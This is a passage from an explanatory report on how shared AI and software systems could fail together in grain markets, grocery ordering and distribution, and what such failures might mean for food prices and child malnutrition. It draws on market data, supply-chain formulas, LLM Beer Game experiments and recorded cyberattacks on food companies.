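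This is a demanding test because every message agreed and no trader had another source of information. Each simulated market used copies of a single model, so the experiment does not show how a mix of models would behave. Ross and colleagues note that real markets involve many related assets and traders who adapt.

A comparable event in grain would be a false crop estimate that all the funds' systems used and none could check. In 1970, reports that half the American maize crop might be lost moved Chicago prices with no software involved.

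### Why grain is harder to misprice for long

Traders in the simulation learned the asset's value only from a message. Wheat also has a use, and anyone who holds a futures contract until it expires must deliver wheat or accept delivery. If futures rise far above the cash price plus storage, a merchant can buy wheat, sell futures and deliver the wheat for a profit. If futures fall too low, a mill can buy them and take delivery. These trades bring the two prices closer together, though the Kansas figures show that this effect can be weak for years.

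A price that is too high also leaves grain unsold. Suppose trading programs hold the world wheat price 20% too high, and that each 1% rise in price creates a surplus of 0.2% of supply because consumers use less and farmers grow more. The surplus would then be 4% of the world's wheat, or about 32 million tonnes a year, and somebody would have to pay to store it. Funds that trade only futures do not buy that wheat, so the price falls unless governments, merchants or households hoard it.

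This protection depends on how much grain is in storage and who controls it. Merchants can sell when prices rise if their silos are full, but when silos are nearly empty they have little to sell, and a mistaken fear of shortage is harder to disprove. ETC Group (2026), a campaign group, estimates that five merchants handle 70–80% of the grain and oilseeds traded worldwide. If their systems relied on the same wrong forecast as the funds' systems, the merchants might hold grain back when selling it would correct the price. No one has documented such a case.

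Official harvest reports give traders a regular check on prices that does not depend on what other traders believe, but they also give many traders the same signal. Yang found in *Essays on Price and Volatility Dynamics in Agricultural Commodity Markets* that most reports from the US Department of Agriculture make simultaneous extreme price moves in soybeans, maize and wheat more likely. Hu and Mallory (2022) review studies in which the reports also affected futures in Brazil and China. A correct report is supposed to move markets, even several at once. But if many funds use the same language model to read the report and the model misreads a table, they could all trade on the same error.

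A price rise lasting days could also grow into a crisis if it frightened governments into banning exports, as many did in 2007–08. This is the most plausible route from a trading error to months of high food prices, because an export ban removes physical grain from the market. It is an inference, though, because ministers in 2007 were reacting to low stocks and long price rises as well as the latest price.

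### Did speculators cause the 2008 price rise?

The longest-running argument about traders and food prices concerns index funds, which buy a fixed basket of commodity futures and replace the contracts as they expire. In May 2008 Michael Masters, a hedge fund manager, told a US Senate committee that money in such funds had grown from $13 billion in 2003 to $260 billion. He argued that pension funds and other large investors were buying futures regardless of price, and that this new demand pushed up food and fuel prices.

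The agricultural economists Scott Irwin and Dwight Sanders disagreed. They argued that if index funds had raised prices, changes in the funds' positions should have come before price changes, and mostly they did not. Prices also rose for commodities in which index funds held little or nothing, such as rice, but rose little for livestock, in which the funds were heavily invested. Grain stocks also shrank in 2007, though they should have grown if funds had pushed prices too high, because some grain would have gone unsold.

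Masters' supporters argue that speculation could inflate prices without a visible rise in stocks. If consumers barely respond to price, an inflated price leaves only a small surplus, and official figures miss grain that households and governments hoard. Tests of whether one week's figures predict the next week's can also miss an effect that builds up slowly.

Later research mostly supports Irwin and Sanders on the main question. Boyd, Harris and Li surveyed the studies in 2018 and found little evidence that speculators generally destabilise prices. *Booms and Busts in Chinese Agricultural Markets*, however, cites a study by Gilbert that found speculative bubbles in soybeans in 2006–08, though not in maize or wheat. Speculators may also stop steadying the market when, for example, they lose money and cannot keep buying.

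The dispute continues partly because speculation is hard to measure. *Does the financialization of agricultural commodities impact food security?* (2025) uses trading volume and the number of open contracts, but both also rise when farmers and mills buy more protection against price changes. The evidence on index funds applies only partly to AI, because index funds ignore news, while AI traders would respond to it together. Low grain stocks, expensive oil, biofuel demand and export bans remain better supported than speculation as the main causes of the 2008 price spike.

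### Price limits and trading halts

Exchanges try to stop panics by limiting how far a price may move in a day. Twice a year, the Chicago exchange sets its grain limits at about 7% of the recent average price. For wheat at $6.28 a bushel, the limit is about 45 cents. Trading can continue at the limit price but not beyond it. If enough contracts end the day at the limit, the next day's limit rises by half, to about 70 cents.

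With these daily limits, the price of wheat would take at least ten trading days to double. In that time, people can check a rumour, and merchants can arrange to sell grain. The delay is probably long enough to stop a software error from causing a food price crisis.

Short pauses in trading can stop fast-moving errors. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, American shares lost nearly $1 trillion in value within minutes. A five-second pause in trading of the main share futures contract gave buyers enough time to return, and prices recovered most of the loss within half an hour. CME also uses brief automatic pauses in its grain markets.

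A pause in trading helps only if someone uses the time to reach a different conclusion. If every fund's model misreads the same report, the models will place the same orders when trading resumes. Traders who expect the market to reach its limit may also rush to close their positions first, which pushes the price toward the limit sooner. Once a market is stuck at its limit, a grain elevator cannot sell the futures it needs for protection and may stop bidding for farmers' grain. Chicago wheat futures were at or near their limit for about a week in March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. Because the war threatened supply, the limits delayed the price rise but did not prevent it.

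In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026) model groups of AI agents built on the same underlying model and prove that monitoring and halts cannot reduce the chance of an irreversible disaster. The proof assumes that reviewers cannot intercept the irreversible action, which nearly guarantees the result. This assumption fits an instant payment better than a grain futures order, which the trader can usually reverse at some cost. It also fits the bankruptcy of a grain elevator that cannot reopen in time for harvest.

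In 2015 the CFTC proposed controls at trading firms, brokers and exchanges to catch bad orders before they reach the market, but it withdrew the proposal in 2020. Grain businesses also value the hours when markets are closed, and the National Grain and Feed Association argued in NGFA (2025) that round-the-clock trading would raise costs and volatility. It also wants better information on who holds which positions. According to Feed & Grain's *NGFA pushes for faster commodity trading reports*, the CFTC publishes traders' positions three days late, and the figures omit positions opened and closed on the same day.

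Exchange rules also do not cover grain traded elsewhere. Chicago's rice futures market is small, and most of the world's rice trade is directly between exporters and importers. When the Philippines received offers above $1,000 a tonne in 2008, no exchange could have stopped the trading.

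## Does optimised distribution leave less room for error?

High grain prices take weeks or months to affect shoppers, but a distribution failure can empty a shelf within a day, because most shops hold little fresh food. Software increasingly decides how much they stock.

### What the software decides

Every day a supermarket chain must decide how much of each of several thousand products to send to each shop. Forecasting software, much of which now uses machine learning, estimates sales from past sales, prices, weather and holidays. Replenishment software subtracts what the shop already has and what is on its way, then orders the difference. Other programs tell warehouse staff what to pick, assign pallets to lorries and sequence the stops to fit drivers' hours and delivery slots. Staff typically check only the orders that look unusual.

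A few companies supply this software to many of the largest chains. The American company Blue Yonder sells programs for forecasting, automated ordering, warehouses and transport, according to BeyondMachines' *Supply chain software provider Blue Yonder reports ransomware attack*. It has more than 3,000 customers, and ITPro's *Blue Yonder ransomware attack disrupts grocery, retail, and hospitality firms* (2024) lists Tesco, Sainsbury's, Asda and Morrisons among them. Those four sell roughly three-fifths of Britain's groceries. GBHackers' *Blue Yonder ransomware attack* counts 76 of the world's 100 largest retailers as customers. Competitors include Finland's RELEX and Germany's SAP. Retailers also sell software to one another. Walmart has offered its route planner to other companies since 2024, and says the planner saved its own drivers 30 million miles.

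Two chains that buy forecasting software from the same supplier may get different forecasts, because the software usually learns from each chain's own sales. But they share the supplier's code, and some chains also run it on the supplier's computers.

### How better forecasts shrink stock

A shop needs enough stock to cover expected sales, plus some extra for days when customers buy more than the forecast. The extra is its safety stock. Suppose daily forecast errors are independent and have a standard deviation of σ. Over a lead time of L days, which is the wait between ordering and delivery, their variances add up to Lσ², so the standard deviation is σ√L. The shop multiplies this by a service factor z, which depends on how often it is willing to run out:

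$$SS = z\,\sigma\sqrt{L}$$

If errors follow a bell curve, z = 2.33 means that the shop runs out in 1% of delivery cycles.

Suppose a shop sells 100 cartons of milk a day, waits two days for a delivery and has a typical forecast error of 30 cartons. It needs a safety stock of 99 cartons. If a better model reduces the error to 20 cartons, a safety stock of 66 gives the same protection. The milk is fresher, and the shop throws less of it away.

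But safety stock also helps when a lorry fails to arrive. The 99 cartons would last about a day, and the 66 about two-thirds of a day. The formula leaves out this benefit because it includes only variation in demand.

A fuller formula adds variation in the lead time. If average daily demand is d and the lead time has a standard deviation of σ_L days, the shop needs

$$SS = z\sqrt{L\sigma^2 + d^2\sigma_L^2}.$$

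If deliveries vary by half a day, the better forecast reduces the safety stock only from 153 cartons to 134, so a retailer that uses this version keeps most of its protection against late lorries. However, the software estimates the variation in delivery times (σ_L) from past deliveries, so the estimate does not account for a two-week stoppage if none has happened before.

A retailer could also keep all 99 cartons and use the better forecast to cut its risk of running out from 1 in 100 delivery cycles to about 1 in 4,000. Fresh food spoils and storage costs money, so retailers have good reason to cut stock instead. They rarely publish how they have divided the gain between lower stock and fewer shortages.

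### Ten shops and one warehouse

Chains reduce stock further by keeping much of it in a warehouse that serves many shops, on the assumption that a busy day in one shop will coincide with a quiet day in another. By the variance formula for correlated errors, n shops with errors of size σ and correlation ρ have a combined error with a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{n+n(n-1)\rho}.$$

Ten shops that each hold their own safety stock need 10 times as much as one shop. If they pool their stock and their demands are independent, they need only 3.2 times as much, which saves 68%. If the correlation between their demands (ρ) is 0.5, they need 7.4 times as much, and pooling saves only 26%.

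If a warehouse manager assumes that demands are independent when their correlation is 0.5, stock planned to run out in 1% of cycles will run out in about 16%. Demand can become highly correlated quickly, as it did in March 2020, when shoppers in many countries stocked up on pasta and flour in the same week.

Better forecasts can increase the correlation between shops' errors even as they reduce those errors. Suppose each shop's error variance is 900, of which 100 comes from something all the shops share, such as the weather, and 800 is specific to the shop. A new model reduces the specific part to 300 and leaves the shared part unchanged. Each shop's typical error falls by a third, from 30 cartons to 20. The error for all ten shops together falls only from 134 to 114, or 15%, because errors specific to single shops already partly cancelled out. A chain that cut its warehouse stock by a third,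 to match the improvement at its shops, would cut too much.

### Why orders swing more than sales

Orders to suppliers usually vary more than sales to customers, and the swings grow at each step from the shop back to the factory. This is called the bullwhip effect, and it can occur even when nobody panics.

Suppose a shop forecasts daily sales by averaging the last five days, and orders enough to cover a two-day lead time. One day it sells 10 cartons more than usual. It orders 10 to replace them. Its five-day average has also risen by 2, so it wants 4 more cartons to cover the next two days, and its order is 14 above normal. When the busy day drops out of the average, the shop orders 4 fewer than normal. In general, with lead time L, averaging period p and sales D, the order q is

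$$q_t=\left(1+\frac{L}{p}\right)D_{t-1}-\frac{L}{p}\,D_{t-p-1}.$$

If sales on different days are independent, the variance of orders divided by the variance of sales is therefore

$$\left(1+\frac{L}{p}\right)^2+\left(\frac{L}{p}\right)^2=1+\frac{2L}{p}+\frac{2L^2}{p^2}.$$

With L = 2 and p = 5, this gives 2.12. Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000) proved in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain* that this expression is a lower bound, because recalculating safety stock from recent errors can only add to the variation.

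If a wholesaler and a distributor treat the orders they receive the way a retailer treats its sales, the minimum ratio of order variance to customer demand variance multiplies at each step and reaches 9.5 after three. If all three can see what customers buy at the till, the minimum is 6.3. Sharing sales data reduces the swings in orders, but delays still cause them.

AI could reduce or worsen the effect, depending on how it forecasts demand. Averaging demand over 20 days would lower the ratio from 2.12 to 1.22, but such a slow forecast would miss real changes. A good model can predict that extra demand from a football final or a hot weekend will not last, and leave the next order unchanged. A model that treats every jump as a trend will pass larger swings to suppliers than a simple average would. If many retailers use models that respond too strongly to the same events, their extra orders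 will reach the wholesaler on the same day.

### AI agents in the Beer Game

The Beer Game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s, reproduces the bullwhip effect with four players acting as a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Every week, each player decides how much to order from the next one up the chain. Deliveries take about two weeks, only the retailer sees what customers buy, and players pay for both surplus stock and late orders. People often order too much because they forget about the beer already on its way.

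In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) had language models play all four roles and compared them with more than 100 Georgia Tech students who had played under the same conditions. The best AI setup incurred costs up to 80% lower than the student teams did. Older models, used without help, incurred roughly twice the students' costs.

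Results varied widely between identical games. Over 30 runs, agents using OpenAI's GPT-5 mini had an average cost of 3,927, but their worst run cost 8,644. The standard deviation of costs ranged from 26% of the average for Alibaba's Qwen-3 4B to 52% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The retailer's orders hardly changed from one run to the next, while the distributor's and the factory's changed a lot. This happened even when customers bought exactly four units every week, so the models' own decisions caused the instability.

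Asking a model the same question 10 or 100 times and taking the most common answer did not steady its orders, because the model repeated the same mistakes, such as overreacting to unfilled orders, in most of its answers. A fixed budget that stopped agents from placing huge orders worked better, reducing costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick.

Training on simulated supply chains helped most. Qwen's average cost fell from 1,585 to 952, and the cost of its worst run fell from 2,847 to 1,353. Long and colleagues trained one model on the experience of all four players and gave each player a copy. When they trained four separate models, each on its own player's costs, extreme orders persisted. A shared model can make a supply chain steadier if it has learned how the whole chain works. But the training varied only customer demand, so all four copies would be equally unprepared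 if a warehouse stopped shipping.

The bullwhip effect persisted in another version of the game, in which customer demand varied randomly but the players knew the range and the odds. Jiang, Hong and colleagues expected it to disappear under these conditions, but in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) they found that the variance of orders rose by 74–82% along the chain with models from DeepSeek and OpenAI. Letting the players see one another's stock reduced the variance for every model, and for GPT-5 it fell from an average of 31 to 14. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), which repeats the setup of an earlier human study with language models, reports that sharing this information also helped the human players but did not eliminate the effect.

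Jiang and colleagues also tested a simple rule that sets each order from recent demand, and found no statistically significant bullwhip effect. They considered this a weakness because they wanted to imitate human managers realistically, but it would be an advantage for a grocer and a reason not to use a language model for routine orders. The typical human team was about as steady as the AI teams, but a few human teams had enormous swings that the AI teams avoided.

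The game has one product that never spoils, and each player has a single supplier. Real grocers mostly use forecasting software built for the task, which orders more steadily than the untrained language models in these tests. The experiments are more relevant to newer agents that can make procurement decisions without asking a manager.

### What happened when shared systems stopped

The table covers the main recorded cases in which a cyberattack or a software fault disrupted food companies or farms. Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays.

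| Case | Cause | What was shared | Duration | Effect on shelves | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JBS, 2021 | Ransomware | One company's computers, used by all its US beef plants | About four days | Very little | Other meat companies, cold stores, back-up data |
| NEW Cooperative, 2021 | Ransomware | One system for handling grain and animal feed | At least several days | None reported | Staff took in grain and sent out feed by other means |
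| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Faulty update | Security software on 8.5 million computers | Hours to days | Tills and card payments failed in some shops | Cash, repairs by hand |
| Blue Yonder, 2024 | Ransomware | Software that several retailers ran on the supplier's computers | Five days at Sainsbury's, longer at Morrisons | Gaps in fresh food in some British shops | Back-up systems, manual work |
| Co-op (UK), 2025 | Intrusion | One chain's ordering and stock systems | Several weeks | Empty shelves, worst in remote places | Extra deliveries for island shops |
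| United Natural Foods, 2025 | Intrusion | One wholesaler that supplies 30,000 shops | Several weeks | Empty shelves in some shops | Orders taken by hand |
| Supermarket refrigerators, 2026 | Hostile commands | Refrigeration controllers from a few makers | One night in each wave, then repairs | Spoiled food in more than 400 shops in France alone | Staff threw food away and restocked |
| US Department of Agriculture, 2026 | Intrusion | Mapping, payment and contract systems for farmers | About five days | None reported | Farmers waited for their money |

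These cases show how much food companies depend on shared suppliers. None of them began with a wrong forecast or a bad decision by an AI model. Blue Yonder sells AI forecasting, but the attack on its hosted systems cut customers off from the software, and no retailer reported ordering the wrong amount because of a model.

Large initial shutdowns did not always cause large losses of food. After a ransomware attack, JBS closed all its American beef plants, which process nearly 20% of the country's meat according to Cybersecurity Guide, and paid an $11 million ransom. The company said it lost less than one day's production. Meat already in cold stores and lorries covered the gap, and the plants could work extra shifts afterwards.

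The Blue Yonder attack began on 21 November 2024. Sainsbury's service was back by the following Tuesday, but Morrisons was still using back-up systems for fresh food, according to ABC News' *Ransomware attack on software supplier disrupts operations for Starbucks and other retailers*. Morrisons warned its wholesale and convenience customers that only 60% of some lines might be available, according to BeyondMachines. RetailDetail's *Ransomware attack hits retailers worldwide* (2024) describes empty shelves in some shops.

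The damage stayed small partly because many Blue Yonder customers ran the software on their own computers or with another hosting company, and had no trouble. Even within Morrisons, tinned and frozen goods were unaffected, according to Logistics Matters' *Blue Yonder responds to ransomware attack* (2024). Counting all of Blue Yonder's customers would have greatly overstated how many could fail together.

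United Natural Foods, the main wholesaler to the American supermarket chain Whole Foods, shut down its entire network after an intrusion on 5 June 2025 (CyberScoop, 2025) and paused deliveries. It switched to manual orders (Cybersecurity Dive, 2025). By 16 July, its chief executive said operations were back to normal (Distribution Strategy Group, *UNFI Restores Operations After Cyberattack, Cuts Profit Outlook for Fiscal 2025*, 2025).

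SecurityWeek's *United Natural Foods Projects Up to $400M Sales Hit From June Cyberattack* (2025) reports the company's estimate of $350–400 million in lost sales. Cybersecurity Dive later put the company's sales for the quarter at $7.7 billion, so the loss equalled four or five days of sales, although the disruption lasted for weeks. Manual work evidently replaced a large part of the normal flow. Customers could also buy elsewhere, so shoppers probably went without less food than the wholesaler's lost sales suggest.

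The Co-op attack mattered most where customers had no other shop. Co-op is the only supermarket in some villages on the Scottish islands, and it sent its most remote shops two or three times the usual share of available stock. A national average of food on shelves would not have shown how these shops were affected.

### Refrigerators in October 2026

On the night of 11 October 2026, attackers triggered the defrost function of refrigeration units in French supermarkets. About 300 Intermarché and Netto shops and almost 100 Coopérative U shops lost cooling, according to French media reports cited in *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets* (Martin, 2026). *Cyberattack destroys food at hundreds of French grocery stores* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that some refrigerators passed 50°C. Shops threw away spoiled food, and some units caught fire, according to *Hackers turn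 up the heat in refrigerators at hundreds of supermarkets* (CBS News, 2026). French authorities later blamed Iran.

These chains are separate, competing businesses, but many of their shops used controllers from the same Danish company, Danfoss. Danfoss confirmed that the attack affected a "limited number" of its systems, mostly older products, according to B.T.'s *Danfoss-systemer ramt i cyberangreb på franske supermarkeder* (2026). Inspecting the chains' wholesalers or forecasting software would not have revealed that they shared a controller supplier.

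Buying from another manufacturer did not fully protect shops. *French Supermarket Cyber-Attack Impacts More Refrigeration Controllers* (Poireault, 2026) reports that at least two French shops with Dixell controllers also had trouble. On 2 November the attackers struck shops in several other countries, including Sweden, Belgium, Luxembourg and Estonia (ABC News, *Freezers at supermarkets in several European countries hit by apparent cyberattacks*, 2026). The attacks that day affected controllers from both Danfoss and a competitor, Copeland, according to B.T.'s *Danfoss involveret i cyberangreb* (2026). Two makers' products would rarely fail by accident on the same night, but an attacker can target both at once.

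Danfoss told reporters that the November attacks involved the same models as the French ones. Some of these devices were still unprotected after three weeks of publicity. Protecting them all means finding and fixing thousands of old devices in shops.

Security researchers at Claroty had earlier shown that an attacker could turn off a Danfoss controller's cooling while the device still reported normal temperatures to staff. Martin adds that nobody knows whether the French attackers used those flaws. A hidden fault would be worse than an obvious one, because staff would not start moving the food until it had spoiled.

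*Hackers Are Targeting US Farms and Food Companies* (Ashford, 2025) cites figures from the security company Check Point showing that cyberattacks on agriculture rose 101% worldwide in a year and 38% in the United States. Check Point sells protection against such attacks, and most attempts fail, so the figures are a poor measure of harm.

In November 2026 a breach at the US Department of Agriculture affected farmers rather than shops, at a time when they were selling grain and repaying loans. The department's farm production branch shut down its mapping, payment and contract systems, and an official expected most to return by the end of the week, according to ABC News' *USDA hit with cyberattack* (2026). DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026), in *USDA grapples with security breach as IT staff take multiple systems offline*, reported that it was unclear who was responsible or whether they had taken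 data. A five-day delay in November is inconvenient, but a longer one in spring could leave some farmers without money for seed.

### A wrong forecast would look different

In the recorded cases, staff noticed the failure within hours and switched to back-up systems, paper or the telephone. If an ordering model underestimated demand, lorries would still leave on time but with too little food, and staff would have no obvious reason to switch.

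Some errors can be hard to detect because they distort the data used to check forecasts. Suppose customers want 100 loaves a day, but a faulty update makes the system send 80. The shop sells all 80. If the software treats sales as demand, it will forecast 80 again, and the next day's sales will appear to confirm the forecast. Good systems correct for this by checking when the shelf was empty, but they need accurate stock records to do so. If a software supplier's correction method were faulty, every chain that used it could under-order at once.

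The case is hypothetical, and several things would limit the damage. Empty shelves are easy to see, shop managers complain, and a chain can raise all its orders by a fixed percentage in an afternoon. A 20% shortfall across a chain would probably last only days, though a 3% error could last much longer because few shoppers would notice it.

### Can AI also find a way round?

Supporters of AI in logistics reply that the same software can detect delays, reroute deliveries and suggest substitute products faster than people can. This is plausible, and companies have an incentive to use it. However, the measured benefits come mostly from ordinary days. In a trial published in 2022 by the Pacific Coast Food Waste Commitment, an American partnership of retailers and governments, AI ordering reduced food waste by about 15% per shop. Shops see that gain every week, while serious outages are rare.

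Nobody seems to have measured how much food AI-based rerouting has saved in a major disruption. The companies in the cases above said they fell back on back-up systems and manual work. This was partly because the attacks disabled the kind of software that would have planned new routes. A rerouting tool is useful in such an emergency only if it runs separately from the failed system and has a recent copy of the stock and order data.

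New routes also need spare capacity. Suppose a wholesaler that supplies 10% of a region's food stops work, and the remaining wholesalers normally use 85% of their capacity. At full capacity they can deliver 106% of what the region needs, so a good plan can replace the lost supply. If optimisation has raised their normal use to 95%, they can deliver only 95% of what the region needs, however good the plan is. Fuller lorries and warehouses make distribution cheaper on ordinary days, but they remove this reserve.

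Substitutes run short in a similar way. If one dairy closes and every retailer's software chooses the same replacement, the first orders will use up its spare milk and the rest will go unfilled. A retailer with a contract for emergency supplies would be safer than one with faster search software, unless the dairy had promised the same milk to several customers.

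## How much hunger could a synchronised failure cause?

A week of empty shelves rarely makes anyone malnourished. Large-scale hunger happens when food is unavailable for months or costs more than poor families can pay. The hunger caused by a failure shared by many AI users therefore depends on how much staple food it removes and how much the world has in reserve.

### How much grain is in reserve

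The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) forecast on 4 December that the world would harvest about 3,000 million tonnes of cereals in 2026 and use 2,974 million in the 2026/27 season. FAO forecast record stocks of 979.9 million tonnes at the end of that season, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *ФАО вновь повысила прогноз запасов зерновых на конец сезона* (2026). That is 33% of a year's use, or about four months' supply.

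China holds nearly half of the reserve. The Agricultural Market Information System's *Market Monitor* (2026) gives world totals with and without China, and the difference between its September figures puts 45% of the world's wheat stocks, 50% of its maize and 49% of its rice in China. Outside China, stocks of the three grains cover 22% of a year's use, or less than three months. The US Department of Agriculture counts less grain in storage, and its forecast works out at about two months. China does not normally export much grain, so its reserves help other countries mainly by letting it import less in a bad year.

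Some of the world's grain stocks cannot reach a port. FAO attributes most of this season's increase in stocks to wheat piling up in Russia and Ukraine, where disruption in the Black Sea limits shipping. *Global Wheat Stocks Head for a Record* (Good, 2026) reports that Ukraine's wheat stocks will more than double, to 13.1 million tonnes. This grain raises the world total but does not help a mill in Kenya. Only about 17% of cereals are traded internationally, so a loss that is small relative to the harvest can be large relative to trade.

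### What a 1% or 5% loss does to prices

The elasticities of staple food, which measure how much farmers and consumers respond to price, are hard to estimate because prices and quantities affect each other. Roberts and Schlenker (2013), in *Identifying Supply and Demand Elasticities of Agricultural Commodities*, solved this problem by using past harvests. Bad weather in one year reduces stocks and raises the price that farmers expect for the next crop. Last year's weather has little other influence on this year's planting, so the change in planting shows how farmers respond to price. Roberts and Schlenker combined maize, wheat, rice and soybeans into one total, measured in calories.

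In a follow-up, Berry, Roberts and Schlenker (2012), in *Identifying Agricultural Demand and Supply Elasticities*, put the elasticity of demand at −0.05 and that of supply at 0.11. If the price doubled, people would use only about 5% fewer calories and farmers would grow about 11% more. With no government shielding its consumers, the earlier formula for a shortage of a fraction s gives

$$\frac{\Delta p}{p}\approx\frac{s}{0.05+0.11}=6.25\,s$$

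An unexpected loss of 1% raises the price by about 6%, and a loss of 5% by about 31%. Roberts and Schlenker similarly estimate that American biofuel rules, which divert roughly 5% of the world's staple calories into fuel, raise food prices by about 30%, or 20% if a third of those calories return as animal feed.

Biofuel rules last for years, though, which gives farmers time to plant more. After a harvest fails, nobody can grow a replacement until the next season, so only stored grain and lower consumption can fill the gap in the meantime. Bernard de Raymond and colleagues point out that food has no equivalent of the central bank that can inject money into a failing financial system.

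| What can adjust | 1% loss | 5% loss |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers and farmers | 6% | 31% |
| Consumers only | 20% | 100% |
| Consumers only, with stocks covering half the loss | 10% | 50% |
| The same, but new export bans and subsidies shield half the market | 20% | 100% |

Drawing on stocks halves the price rise in the third row, but government action cancels that reduction in the fourth. Covering half of a 5% loss would take 75 million tonnes, which is 8% of world stocks but 16% of the wheat, maize and rice held outside China. The table's percentages describe an average year and are approximations for small changes, so they probably understate the largest ones. The elasticities come from decades in which many governments already shielded their consumers, so the last row should include only additional barriers.

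### Food prices and child wasting

Headey and Ruel (2023), in *Food inflation and child undernutrition in low and middle income countries*, linked monthly food prices to 130 household surveys from 44 countries, covering 1.27 million children under five. They looked at how the price of food, relative to other prices, had changed in the three months before each child was weighed and measured. A child has wasting if its weight is far too low for its height. Wasting usually results from a recent loss of food or an illness, and it carries a high risk of death.

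A 5% rise in the relative price of food was associated with a 9% higher risk of wasting and a 14% higher risk of severe wasting. About 13% of the children had wasting to begin with, so a 9% higher risk means roughly one more child with wasting in every 85. The association was strong even in babies under six months, probably because their mothers had eaten less during pregnancy.

The same price rise increased the risk by 15% for children in poor households, meaning those with few possessions, and by 6% for others. Among rural families, those without farmland faced a 16% increase and those with land about 9%. City children were less affected than rural ones, even though their parents buy nearly all their food. They have better clinics and start out better fed. The households most at risk from a price shock are therefore poor, own no land and live in countries that import much of their grain.

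The association may overstate the effect of prices alone. Headey and Ruel adjust for differences between countries, regional trends and seasons, but a drought that raises food prices can also put farm labourers out of work. Over several years, higher food prices can even reduce poverty in farming regions, because farmers hire more people and wages rise. Vellakkal, Fledderjohann and colleagues (2015), in *Food Price Spikes Are Associated with Increased Malnutrition among Children*, found a similar link between prices and malnutrition in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh.

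Only part of a rise in world grain prices reaches household food bills. Suppose half of the rise passes through to local markets, grain takes 30% of what a household spends on food, and food takes 40% of its budget. A 31% rise in the world price then makes food 4.7% more expensive, or 2.7% more expensive relative to everything else. By Headey and Ruel's estimate, that would mean about 640,000 more children with wasting for every 100 million in the affected countries. A 6% rise, from a 1% loss, would mean about 130,000. If the world price doubled, the figure would be about two million, though this extrapolates well beyond the price changes the surveys usually captured.

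### When several harvests fail together

Weather already causes correlated failures large enough to show what a severe case would look like. Climate patterns such as El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, can bring drought to several producing regions in the same year. Bernard de Raymond and colleagues cite research showing that losses within a producing region correlate more strongly when they are extreme. A correlation averaged mostly over ordinary years would therefore understate the danger.

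A 2018 simulation by Tigchelaar and colleagues estimated the chance that the four largest maize exporters all lose more than 10% of their crop in the same year. That chance is close to zero in today's climate, but it rises to 7% with 2°C of warming and 86% with 4°C if farmers do not adapt. In 2015 the insurance market Lloyd's of London described a scenario in which a strong El Niño, followed by crop diseases, cuts world output of maize by 10% and of wheat and rice by 7% each. With 2026 harvests, the loss would be about 225 million tonnes of grain, or more than 8% of the three crops combined.

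The technical failures recorded so far have been much smaller. The highest estimate of losses from the solar storm of May 2024, made under the least favourable assumptions, is equivalent to about 11 million tonnes of maize, or 0.4% of today's cereal harvest. The ransomware attacks and software outages at food companies delayed or spoiled food but did not measurably reduce the world's supply.

The 2026 Iran war may be a closer model for a shared fertiliser error, because it closed the Strait of Hormuz and made fertiliser expensive for farmers in many countries at once. AMIS summarised a simulation by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, in which oil costs $115 a barrel, about 53% more than expected, and farmers respond by using less fertiliser. Cereal output falls by about 5% in South Africa, more than 3% in Türkiye and 2% in India, and farm prices rise by 4.5% in 2026 and 8.3% in 2027.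 Rich countries lose less because they have more suppliers and waste less fertiliser.

Estimates from models of the global food system should have wide margins of error. Paulus and colleagues compared five ways of modelling the system and found them weakest at showing how shocks spread and grow, which matters most for a correlated failure.

### Three AI failures of different lengths

The cases below are hypothetical, and the figures in them are rough.

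| Failure | Duration | Who is exposed | Main buffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong fertiliser or sowing advice | One season | Farms that follow it, then buyers of that crop | Grain stocks, other regions, correction before the next season |
| Trading spike | Minutes to weeks | Importers that must buy during it | Price limits, existing contracts, stored grain |
| Ordering systems down | One week | Shoppers of the affected chains | Manual orders, other shops, food at home |

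Farmers who follow advice to apply 11% too little nitrogen, the error discussed earlier, lose 1.4% of their yield. To remove 1% of the world's cereals, that error would have to reach more than two-thirds of world production. If a faulty service halved the dose, yields would fall by 13%, and the error would need to reach only 8% of production. If it were confined to the United States, which grows about a seventh of the world's cereals, it would have to affect more than half of the country's grain, and fertiliser dealers would have to fail to notice that they had sold half the usual amount. A loss of 5% would require halved doses on 38% of the world's crop.

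Sowing advice could do more harm. Up to 20 million Indian farmers may have acted on the 2025 monsoon messages. If a false start to the rains led that many rice growers to sow too early, and each lost half a tonne from having to sow again, India would lose 10 million tonnes of rice. That is a third of a percent of the world's cereals, but nearly 2% of its rice and about a sixth of the 61 million tonnes that countries trade. India is the largest rice exporter and might restrict its sales, as it did in 2007. The government's large rice reserves could cover the loss if it chose to keep exporting.

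If trading programs pushed up wheat prices by 30% for a month and half the rise reached consumers, a poor household that spends 20% of its food budget on wheat would pay 3% more for food. But most of the rise would not reach consumers, because millers buy ahead and many importing governments hold a month or more of wheat. Only countries that had to buy that month would pay the full increase.

The price spike becomes dangerous if it frightens ministers into banning exports. The harm would then last as long as the bans, even if the software error had been gone for weeks.

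Suppose supermarkets sell 80% of a country's food, half of them lose their ordering software for a week, and their staff manage 60% of normal deliveries using telephones and paper. The country would be short of 16% of its food that week, or about one day's supply. Most households have more than that at home. The main risk is to people who buy food day by day because they can't afford to stock up, people in remote places with one shop, and babies who need a particular formula.

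An outage like this would have little effect in a city where most people buy from market stalls. It could do more harm in a refugee camp if the aid agency relied on one system to identify recipients and pay them. A family with no savings or stored food would go hungry if the repair took a week.

### Is the danger too small to matter?

There is a good case that a fertiliser model with an 11% error would cause far less hunger than poverty, war or disease. The world produced 2,985 kilocalories per person per day in 2022, as Paulus and colleagues note, yet 42% of people could not afford a healthy diet. Poverty, war and disease explain most of that hunger. COVID-19 left about 90 million more people hungry in a single year, and war brought famine to Tigray.

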